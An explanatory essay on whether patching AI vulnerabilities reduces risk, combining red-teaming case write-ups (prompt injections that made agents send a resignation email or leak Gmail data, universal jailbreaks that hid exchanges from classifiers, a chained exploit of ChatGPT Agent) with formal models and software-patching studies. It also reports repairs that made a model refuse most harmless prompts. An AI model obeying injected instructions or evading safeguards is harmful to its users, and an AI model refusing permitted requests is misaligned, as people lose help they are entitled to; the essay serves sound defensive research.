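# Does fixing discovered vulnerabilities make AI systems safer, and how can security be measured over time?

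## What counts as a fix, and what would show that risk fell

A vulnerability in an AI system is a flaw that lets someone make the system do what its developer or user meant to prevent. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and Claude, have staff who look for vulnerabilities by attacking the system, which is called red teaming. Outside researchers also report vulnerabilities, often for a reward, and sometimes a company first learns of one when a real user is attacked. A fix is a change the developer then makes to stop the reported attack, and it may be to the model, its filters, its permissions or the software around it.

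Fixing a vulnerability does not necessarily make the system safer. It is hard to tell whether it has, partly because people use the word "fixed" for very different achievements, from blocking one email that a researcher wrote to lowering the number of users who lose money.

### One assistant, two kinds of attack

One example of an AI system is an assistant that handles an office worker's email. Its core is an LLM, which takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around the model lets it open the worker's messages and documents, search the web, and use tools to send messages, edit files or make payments. The developer has also added safeguards, which are any measures that block misuse or hijacking. It trained the model to refuse some requests, set up a smaller model called a classifier to screen inputs and outputs, and made some tools wait for the worker's confirmation.

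In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person typing. Suppose the model refuses to write a program that would lock a rival firm's files for ransom, so the worker disguises the request and gets the program. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of behaviours. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for most harmful requests in a domain such as hacking or biology.

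In a prompt injection, the victim is the worker using the assistant. The attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them against the worker's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. An assistant that can do more can cause more damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on the company's web browser, in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation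 to the chief executive.

The attack surface of this assistant is every input and situation through which someone can attack it: every email, attachment, web page and shared document, combined with every earlier turn of the conversation and every tool. It is enormous and grows whenever the developer adds a feature.

### The kinds of fix

The quickest response is often a filter update. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique. Anthropic's later post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff made another such update. They rewrote the rules that tell the classifier which content to block, produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier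 and checked that it still caught harmful requests. This update was meant to loosen the filter, and in testing it cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Tightening a filter has the opposite effect, and the June classifier flagged more harmless coding requests than the one before it.

Further safety training changes the model itself. For the Atlas browser, OpenAI built an automated attacker, collected the injections that worked, and trained the browser's agent to ignore them. It then released the retrained agent to all users.

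A developer can also restrict what the model may do without changing the model itself. David C recommends that an LLM have no more privileges than the party whose text it is handling, a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Our office assistant would then be unable to send files while it reads a stranger's email. Instructions hidden in the email might still confuse it, but it could not act on them.

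The last kind of fix is an ordinary code change. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two conventional software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a hijacking of the AI agent in an attack that worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Fixing one flaw in such a chain can be enough to stop the attack, even if the model stays as easy to hijack as before.

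Most of these options work around the model because its weakness can't be traced to a single mistake in the code. In conventional software, a programmer can usually find the mistake behind a security hole. SQL injection, a classic attack on websites, works because a database treats text from a visitor as a command. Programmers fixed it by writing queries in a way that keeps commands and data apart, whatever the visitor types. David C explains that an LLM doesn't distinguish between instructions and data, and only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so a programmer can't find and delete a line that makes it obey strangers' emails. Retraining changes the numbers and makes obedience less likely, in ways nobody can fully work out by inspecting the result. Filters for known bad phrases also work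 poorly, because an attacker can always rephrase.

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast more broadly. Common software vulnerabilities come from isolated mistakes that small code changes can often fix, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples (images altered so that an image classifier mislabels them) for over a decade with little progress. Problems in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to fix because the developer cannot repair copies people already have.

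This contrast has exceptions on the software side. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. Ordinary patches can also be incomplete. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists examples in three widely used Python packages, including a PyYAML patch that still let attackers run their own code. Still, a programmer who learns that a patch was incomplete can examine the code to find out why, which is much harder to do with a trained model.

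### Four claims a developer can make

After a fix, a developer may claim any of the following.

1. The reported attack no longer works (the retest claim).
2. Variants of the attack no longer work (the variant claim).
3. Attackers now need more effort to find any attack that works (the effort claim).
4. Less harm occurs (the harm claim).

Each tells a user more than the one before, and each needs evidence of its own.

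To support the retest claim, someone has to run the reported attack on the changed system more than once. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that one retest in which the attack fails is therefore too little evidence, and that a developer should state what failure rate it accepts and on what evidence. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks judged to have succeeded under stated test conditions, and two such rates are comparable only if those conditions match. If an attack still works one time in ten, a single retest misses the problem 90% of the time, and twenty independent retests all miss it about 12% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs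 without a single success. A later update can also bring the flaw back, which engineers call a regression, so testers have to repeat the retest after every subsequent change.

Anthropic says that, on retest, the new classifier blocks the specific technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This claim is clear and useful, but it doesn't cover altered versions of the technique.

Two attacks on ChatGPT show why that matters. In September 2025 the security firm Radware disclosed that a hostile email could make ChatGPT leak data from a user's Gmail account. OpenAI had confirmed and fixed the flaw, according to Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025). Radware reported further problems to OpenAI that same month, leading to a second public disclosure in January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* connects the two pieces of research. By then ChatGPT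 had a protection that stopped it from altering web links to send data out, but the newer attack got data out without altering the links, as SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* describes. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December 2025, about three months after the report. Throughout those months, retesting ChatGPT with the original email might not have revealed any problem.

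Evidence that a fix stops variants of an attack has to come from attacks the developer did not use to build the fix. The best source is an adaptive attacker, who studies the current defence and changes the attack to get around it. Developers can also design a fix for a whole family of attacks, which is better than blocking one exploit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges from the company's classifiers, and that the company restructured its safeguards to address the underlying class of vulnerability. The post gives no success rates for new variants before and after the change, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic intended than of whether the fix worked.

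Even if the variant claim is true and a fix stops a whole family of attacks, the attacker may use a different family. Attackers care about the cost to break, meaning the time, money or number of attempts needed to find an attack that works, and the easiest remaining route determines that cost. If the easiest family takes two hours to exploit and the next easiest takes two and a half, closing the first one completely adds only half an hour.

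To support the claim that a fix made attacks take more effort, a developer needs skilled attackers who may use any method, and a record of how much effort they needed to succeed before and after the fix. The joint work of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, comes fairly close. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI reports that by the end, a universal attack took sophisticated techniques, and developing it set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. Attacks became harder even though the testers had gained months of practice and inside information, which is good evidence that the safeguards improved. The evidence would be better if it included the hours spent and results from a second team new to the system,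 since people who have worked on one system for months may also have used up their best ideas. For Atlas, OpenAI talks about making exploitation harder and reducing real-world risk, but gives no figures for either. It also says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The harm claim is about risk, which is the chance of harm times its size. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). In an invented case, our assistant has a 10% chance per year of a hijacking that costs its owner $50,000, so the risk is $5,000 a year. A filter that halves the chance reduces the risk to $2,500 a year. A payment limit that caps the loss at $5,000 instead reduces the risk to $500 a year, although the assistant is as easy to hijack as before.

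Making attacks harder need not reduce risk. One person may do the difficult work of finding a universal jailbreak and then publish it, after which everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Risk may also rise because the developer signs up ten times as many users or connects the assistant to their bank accounts. Harm can also fall while attacks stay just as frequent. In one scenario that Majumdar and Chavan computed with illustrative numbers, two defenders have the same probability of a break-in, 0.58, but the one that also invests in faster repair has an expected compromise time of 0.25 units, compared with 0.58 for the other. So the four claims can't be ranked so that the highest guarantees the ones below it.

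Evidence for the harm claim has to come from real use: incidents, losses, the number of people exposed, and some estimate of what would have happened without the fix. This evidence is the hardest to get. For example, the first Radware attack leaked data from OpenAI's own cloud, where a victim's security tools would have had little chance of detecting it. When the feared harm is rare and very large, a year without incidents is also weak evidence, because most years would pass without one anyway.

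The Amazon case shows how much the first and last claims can differ. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, an attacker could get that output elsewhere, and blocking it in Fable 5 did little to reduce the risk to the world, however reliably the block works.

### Why counting findings does not measure security

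Developers want to know their system's security posture, meaning how well the deployed system would withstand the attackers it faces. Nobody can observe this directly, so people infer it from tests. The most tempting measure is the number of known flaws.

The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. Suppose the assistant has 100 equally serious flaws, and a small team finds ten. The developer fixes all ten and hires a bigger team, which finds 30% of the remaining 90, or 27. That is nearly three times as many as in the first year, although the assistant started the second year with fewer flaws. Now suppose the developer had instead cut the testing budget after fixing the first ten, and added a payment feature that brought 50 new flaws. A smaller team that finds 5% of the 140 would report seven, fewer than in the first year, even though the assistant had become more dangerous.

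Testers' access affects what they find, just as their effort does. Anthropic gave government testers unprotected versions of its models, documents describing its safeguards, and live scores from its classifiers, and found that this deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI notes that malicious users without the testers' access and skill would have had a much harder time finding some of the failures. A company that had kept the testers out would have had a shorter list of known failures. Measures of security over time therefore need to hold testers' effort and access constant.

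Findings also differ widely in severity. Anthropic and the industry partners in its security programme have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that assist hacking. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the last. If "several" means five, one jailbreak at level 4 is as serious as 125 at level 1. A jailbreak's level can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Even careful ratings can mislead if each finding is rated on its own. The two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until CAISI combined them with a hijacking.

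People do not always agree on what counts as a vulnerability. When an AI researcher posted an apparent bypass of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. The researcher had gotten the model past its conversational refusals, but the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse remained in place. The bypass would count under a definition that includes any answer the model was trained to refuse, but not under Anthropic's.

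## Mathematical models of finding and fixing flaws

Nobody can count the flaws that testers have missed, so any claim that fixing has made a system safer relies on assumptions about those flaws. Majumdar and Chavan state such assumptions exactly in a mathematical model. In the model, an AI system faces a set of possible attacks, each consisting of a specific input and its setting, such as the earlier conversation and the tools the system can use. The current defence stops some attacks and leaves the rest open. In each round, testers look for open attacks and the defender repairs what they find.

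### Three conditions for closing every attack

Suppose there are N possible attacks and no new ones appear. Let V be the set of open attacks at the start of round t, Z the set that testers find during the round, and D the set that the defence stops. Majumdar and Chavan require the following.

1. Whatever has happened so far, testers have a probability of at least ε of finding any given open attack in the next round: P(x ∈ Z) ≥ ε for every x in V (the discovery condition).
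2. The defender repairs every open attack that testers find before the next round starts, so everything in both Z and V is in the next round's D (the repair condition).
3. Later changes never reopen a closed attack, so everything in this round's D is also in the next round's D (the retention condition).

Testers miss any given open attack in a single round with probability at most 1 − ε, and an attack stays closed once they find it, so it survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that any of the N attacks is still open after t rounds is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the defender eventually closes every attack. The rounds need not be independent, and testers can change their methods as they learn, as long as they have at least an ε chance of finding each open attack in every round,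 whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and testers find each one with probability exactly ε = 0.01 in each round. Each attack then has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 rounds, so about seven would still be open. To bring the chance that any survive down to 5%, the defender needs 1,000 × 0.99^t to be at most 0.05, which takes 986 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also give a simpler formula, ln(N/δ)/ε, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure, which gives a slightly more conservative 991 rounds.

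The bound is much more sensitive to ε than to N. With a million attacks instead of a thousand, the defender would need 1,673 rounds. With a thousand attacks and ε = 0.001, it would need 9,899. Since ε has to hold for every open attack, the hardest attack to find determines it. A few flaws that testers almost never find are therefore a bigger problem than a long list of easy ones.

### Repairs that close a whole family

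So far each repair has stopped one attack, but many attacks exploit the same weakness. One good repair might stop a hundred rewordings of the same trick. Majumdar and Chavan call such a group of attacks a patch region.

Suppose testers try one of 1,000 attacks at random each round, and each repair closes only the attack they tried. Early on, testers find an open attack on almost every try. When k attacks remain open, they find one with probability k/1,000 each round, so the next success takes 1,000/k rounds on average. The last attack alone takes 1,000 rounds on average, and closing all 1,000 takes 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 7,485. This is the coupon collector problem, named after a collector who buys random cards until the set is complete. If the attacks instead form ten families of 100, and each repair closes a whole family, closing them all takes an average of 10 ×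 (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds.

The gain depends on how common each family is. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) applies the coupon collector problem to vulnerable regions that testers hit with unequal probabilities. Suppose nine families have 111 attacks each and the tenth has one. Testers then need about 1,000 rounds on average to close all ten families, because they take that long to find the lone attack. After 100 rounds they have almost certainly closed the nine large families and stopped finding anything new, but the lone attack still has a 90% chance of working. Someone who tries attacks at random will rarely succeed against this system, though an adaptive attacker who looks where the testers did not may do much better.

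Repairs also sometimes fail. If a repair closes the whole family of flaws only a quarter of the time, the average number of rounds needed to close ten equal families rises from 29 to 117. The defender still eventually closes them all, provided failed repairs don't damage earlier ones.

### When new attacks keep appearing

The models so far assume that the list of possible attacks never changes, but a real attack surface grows with each new feature. Even raising the limit on input length makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if testers always have some chance of finding each attack once it becomes possible, the defender still closes every attack eventually, though there may never be a time when all of them are closed at once.

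For example, suppose each round adds five attacks, and testers find each open attack with probability 0.01. An attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average, and none stays open forever. The number of open attacks climbs to about 500 and stays there, because testers then close about five attacks per round, as many as are added. Repairs keep the number from growing without limit, but once it levels off, the system is no safer than it was a hundred rounds earlier. Depletion, a fall in the number of flaws left to find, requires repairs to outpace new flaws. Researchers have looked for it in the patching records of ordinary software.

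Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that some attack will get past any fixed set of guardrails, which seems to conflict with all this. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

Vassilev considers the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". It is true of infinitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs have length n or less. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for at least one prompt. Then a program could go through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes up little space, so for large n the program is shorter than n. This contradicts the verified statement that every program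 that outputs the prompt is longer than n, so for large n the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes from this that adversarial prompts exist that evade any policy, but this step is much weaker than the rest. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths. Even a filter that simply blocks everything would let no attack through. A separate theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) deals with this objection by requiring the filter to let innocent prompts pass. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without spending a set amount of computing time. Under that assumption, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

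Even if Vassilev's conclusion is right, it is consistent with the coverage theorems. Vassilev claims that for every defence, some attack gets past it. Majumdar and Chavan claim that for any given attack, some later defence will stop it. Both can be true if the attack that gets through keeps changing. For example, suppose the defender works through an endless numbered list of attacks in order, closing one per round. After round 100, attack 101 still works. After round 101, it no longer works, but attack 102 does.

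In the theorem about closing all N attacks, a single defence stops every attack on the list. If the list contains only some of what an attacker could try, such as short prompts in one language, attacks outside it can still work. If the list contains every possible attack, and every defence the developer could build misses at least one, then the three conditions cannot all hold, because testers would eventually find an attack that the developer cannot block without reopening another.

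Vassilev, who works at the US standards agency NIST, also recommends constant searching and updating. In a June 2026 NIST news release, Vassilev describes the goal as a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". On this view, a defender can succeed without blocking every possible attack, as long as looking for one isn't worth the effort.

### Making attacks not worth the effort

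Majumdar and Chavan analyse that goal as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender and the attacker race to find the same flaw. The defender chooses a discovery rate m, at which it finds and closes the flaw before anyone exploits it, and a repair rate μ, at which it ends a compromise if the attacker finds the flaw first. The attacker then chooses its effort a. If each unit of effort finds flaws at rate r, the attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m).

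A compromise lasts 1/μ on average and earns the attacker v per unit of time. Effort costs c per unit. The attacker's expected profit is therefore

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

The first small unit of effort gives the attacker a chance of about r/m of winning a prize worth v/μ, so it earns about vr/(mμ) and costs c. Each further unit earns less than the one before, so if the first earns no more than c, the attacker doesn't attack. This happens when mμ is at least θ, where θ = vr/c. The defender can reach this threshold by finding flaws faster, repairing compromises faster, or both.

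The benefit of faster repair depends on whether the attacker responds to it. Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative starting values are v = 4 and r = c = m = μ = 1, so θ = 4. The attacker's most profitable effort is then 1, and the chance of a compromise is 50%. The table shows what happens if the defender repairs faster and changes nothing else. Expected compromise time is the chance of a compromise multiplied by its average length.

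| Repair rate μ | Chance of compromise, effort fixed at 1 | Expected compromise time, effort fixed at 1 | Effort of an attacker who responds | Chance of compromise, attacker responds | Expected compromise time, attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

An attacker with fixed effort might send the same malicious email to everybody, whatever the defences are. Against this attacker, faster repair shortens a compromise but doesn't make it less likely. An attacker who responds to faster repair expects to earn less from a break-in, so puts in less effort and wins the race less often. At μ = 4, mμ reaches θ and the attacker gives up. The two defenders described earlier had the same probability of a break-in because the one that repaired faster had also spent less on finding flaws,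 and the two effects cancelled out.

Better defence can also lead the attacker to put in more effort. If the defender raises m from 0.25 to 1 while μ stays at 1, the attacker's optimal effort rises from 0.75 to 1, because the race has become closer. The chance of a compromise still falls, from 75% to 50%. A rise in attempted attacks is therefore not good evidence that a system has become less secure.

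A defender may choose not to deter attackers even when it can. Suppose each unit of compromise time costs the defender 8, each unit of extra discovery rate costs 1.5, and each unit of extra repair rate costs 2. Doing nothing costs 4 in expected losses, and the cheapest way to deter the attacker costs 3.43. The cheapest option overall costs 3.03 in spending and losses combined, but it leaves a one in three chance of a compromise. A developer that ignores losses to its users or to strangers has even less reason to pay for deterrence.

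The game assumes that harm builds up for as long as the compromise lasts. This fits an attacker who quietly reads someone's email every day. It fits less well if the attacker steals a password file in the first minute, or if a jailbroken model gives someone instructions that they can save. Only prevention helps against those harms. For copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, μ is close to zero, so repair cannot deter attackers.

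The attacker's cost c may also fall. If it falls to a quarter of its old value, θ rises from 4 to 16, and the defender who had just managed to deter attacks with m = 1 and μ = 4 again faces a 50% chance of compromise. Automation makes this a realistic worry. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used open-weight models to attack three of Anthropic's models without a human expert. Most attempts failed, but those that worked usually needed only one or two rounds of rewriting.

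### How well AI systems meet the conditions

Majumdar and Chavan verified their coverage theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It is still unclear how well the three conditions describe real AI systems.

The discovery condition fails when testers have a blind spot. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from the security company Sangfor that learns from attacks in live customer traffic. Its update process handles only single requests and single exchanges, so ε is zero for any attack that needs a longer conversation, however long the process runs. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes another self-updating filter, which learns from prompts its detector flags as unusual. Ming and colleagues tested it on six new threats. Its detector never flagged two of them, both kinds of misinformation request that look like ordinary text, so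 the filter learned nothing about them.

Testers can look less often over time, as long as the chance of finding an attack doesn't fall too quickly. Majumdar and Chavan show that an attack eventually gets closed if its chances of discovery, added up over all rounds, grow without limit. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the attack has a 50% chance of staying open forever. Different methods can compensate for one another, so human testers or an incident may still reveal a flaw that automated tests always miss, though by the time an incident reveals it, someone has already been harmed.

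The repair condition is also too optimistic. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected jailbreaks that worked on particular models, then applied four methods that push a model's internal activity towards refusal. They tested the patched models on each jailbreak and 19 variants of it, such as paraphrases and translations. The models refused between 58.5% and 95.6% of these prompts, depending on the method and the model, so even the best repair missed some of them. The models were small and open-weight, and none of the methods involved retraining.

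Some of those repairs also made models much less useful. One method raised the refusal rate of Gemma 4B, a small Google model, from 18.2% to 87.1% on the harmful prompts. The model had answered 98.8% of harmless prompts with similar wording or structure, but after the repair it answered only 28.4%. The coverage theorems don't account for this loss, so an assistant that refuses every request would satisfy them immediately. Repairs to the software around a model involve the same trade-off. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that on average 72.3% of automatically generated patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both.

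Retention matters most, because even rare regressions prevent the defender from finishing. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks with ε = 0.01, if each closed attack has a one in a thousand chance of reopening in any round, the number of open attacks settles at about 91. At that level, new repairs and regressions balance, so more rounds of the same testing don't reduce the number. Majumdar and Chavan leave imperfect retention in the investment game to future work.

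Experiments show that retention of earlier fixes can fail badly. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) repaired models by training a short prefix that is added before every input. On Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, one such patch cut the rate of toxic output on provocative prompts from 92.5% to 18.3%. But when they then trained against gender bias and later against harmful requests, much of the protection against toxic output disappeared, whether they kept training a single patch or combined separate ones.

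Repairs can also last through later updates, at least in filters. Ming and colleagues retrain Sangfor's filter from the same base model in every round, using data kept from all earlier rounds. They measured each version with F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. After six rounds, no threat's score was more than 0.6 points lower than it had been just after the filter was repaired against that threat. *AdaptiveGuard* reports that a filter learned ten attacks one after another and still blocked all ten. These results are encouraging, but both teams tested their own systems on fixed sets of attacks, which nobody adapted to the updated filters. Sangfor's release rule also allows an update to score up to five points lower than the previous version on any earlier threat, so small losses could add up over many rounds.

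Replacing the whole model is a harder test than updating a filter. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own prompt injection test, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4, which means more than ten times as many attacks got through.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless requests, and requiring every new version of a filter to block all the attacks and accept all the harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar regression tests of models, using jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Such tests can catch old flaws that return, but they may reveal little about new ones. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), automated attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 and 33.7% on Gemma 3, although with only three runs per model the difference is tentative.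 Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer who tested a new generation only with attacks that had worked on an old one could have seen nearly all of them fail, even if the new model was easier to attack.

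## Long-run studies of patching in ordinary software

Programmers have been finding and fixing flaws in ordinary software for decades, and public databases record much of this work. These records give mixed evidence on whether fixing flaws leaves fewer to find.

### The case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), questioned whether looking for security flaws does any good. Finding a flaw can help in two ways. First, the software's maker can fix it before an attacker finds it, which helps only if an attacker would also have found it independently, an event called rediscovery. Second, fixing it leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find, which matters only if there are few enough flaws that removing some makes a difference.

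Fixing a flaw also puts users at risk, as Rescorla's model of a flaw's life shows. The flaw enters the software with a new release, and somebody discovers it some time later. If an attacker finds it first, they exploit it privately, perhaps with a few associates, until a defender notices. This private exploitation doesn't happen if a researcher finds the flaw first and tells the maker. In either case, the maker then publishes a patch, from which every other attacker learns that the flaw exists. Many users take months to install the patch, and attackers break into their machines in the meantime.

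Let C_priv be the cost of private exploitation, C_pub the cost of the public exploitation that follows a patch, and p the probability that an attacker would rediscover the flaw if the researcher kept quiet. Reporting the flaw costs C_pub for certain, while silence costs p(C_priv + C_pub) on average. So reporting reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose private exploitation would cost $1 million and public exploitation $4 million. Reporting then costs $4 million and silence has an expected cost of p × $5 million, so reporting is cheaper only if p is above 80%.

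The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. If people find flaws in random order, the chance of rediscovering a particular one is at most the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. If they find 80 of 100 flaws, that share is 80% and fixing them removes most of the flaws, whereas if they find 80 of 10,000, the share is under 1% and fixing them changes almost nothing. If the order is random, a falling rate of discovery would be evidence for both depletion and rediscovery.

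Rescorla looked for a fall in the rate of vulnerability discovery using ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities. There was no reliable downward trend for Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) or FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Rescorla then grouped 1,391 flaws from many programs by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 had a clear decline. There was also a decline across all the flaws combined, but the data covered too few years to include many old flaws, which exaggerates the decline. Even at face value, it was slow. Rescorla gives the time to find half the flaws as about 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another, and the fitted curve implies 2.8.

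Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant discovery rate. He did not show that the rate was constant, since a modest decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 39 flaws spread over three years. Still, his argument shifted the burden of proof to those who assumed that patching was making software safer, because the best available data did not show it.

### A slow decline in OpenBSD

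Ozment and Schechter replied with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). ICAT often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, so the flaws it listed looked younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first and keep a public archive of every change to the code. For each flaw, they searched the archive for the changes that introduced and fixed it. They covered 15 versions over 7.5 years and found 140 flaws.

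Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study began in May 1998. No new flaws could join this group, so it is a good test of whether flaws run out as people find them. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. In a statistical model fitted to the dates, the rate fell from 0.051 a day at the start to 0.024 at the end, or from one every 20 days to one every 42. By the model's estimate, people had found about 68% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 42. Even with this security-minded team, it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws.

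The decline is much smaller once newer flaws are included, because developers were adding new flaws while they fixed old ones. Each OpenBSD version was current for about six months. Ozment and Schechter counted 55 old flaws discovered during the first seven of these periods and 29 during the last seven, a fall of 47%. For flaws of any age, the counts were 73 and 60, a fall of 18%.

The decline could also reflect less searching for flaws, which Ozment and Schechter could not measure. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people find and fix more flaws, or that it takes more people to handle a larger number of flaws.

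### Projects that keep growing

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, bringing the total to 263 flaws, and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, known flaws per line of code fell from release to release. Newly written code had no such trend, so the improvement came from repairing old code rather than writing safer code.

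Part of that fall may arise because people have had less time to search recent releases, which may contain flaws that nobody has found yet, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. How much this matters depends on how long flaws usually stay hidden. Shi and colleagues put the median for Firefox at 308 days, but they dated each flaw from the latest change to the faulty lines and counted only time from 2011 onward. A study that averaged over all the relevant changes put it at 1,082 days. If that figure is right, several years of recent releases would look safer than they are.

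*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of its kind. It covers 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, the browser that Google Chrome is based on. The researchers wrote a program to estimate when each flaw entered the code, and checked it against 1,171 flaws whose origin was known. Estimates for single flaws were often wrong by years, but the errors mostly cancelled out, and the average estimate was 117 days too long. Flaws stayed in the code for about four years on average, with project averages ranging from about two years in Chromium to nearly nine in the network tool Tcpdump.

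The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that flaws are getting older because the code is, and that developers add flaws at least as fast as they fix them, than that developers now add few flaws and are working through a backlog of old ones. If developers were clearing a backlog, young flaws should have become rare among those fixed, but the distribution of ages kept the same shape, with many young flaws and progressively fewer old ones. Firefox was an exception, with ages that were stable or falling slightly.

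These findings are consistent if patching leaves fewer flaws in old code while new code adds more, as in the earlier model where new attacks keep appearing.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument also depends on rediscovery being rare. Ozment tested this in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), using security bulletins in which Microsoft credits the people who report flaws. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited someone for 182 flaws, and at least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7%. Three people separately reported one flaw within nine weeks in 2004. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone, and repeat reports could count only if they arrived before the patch.

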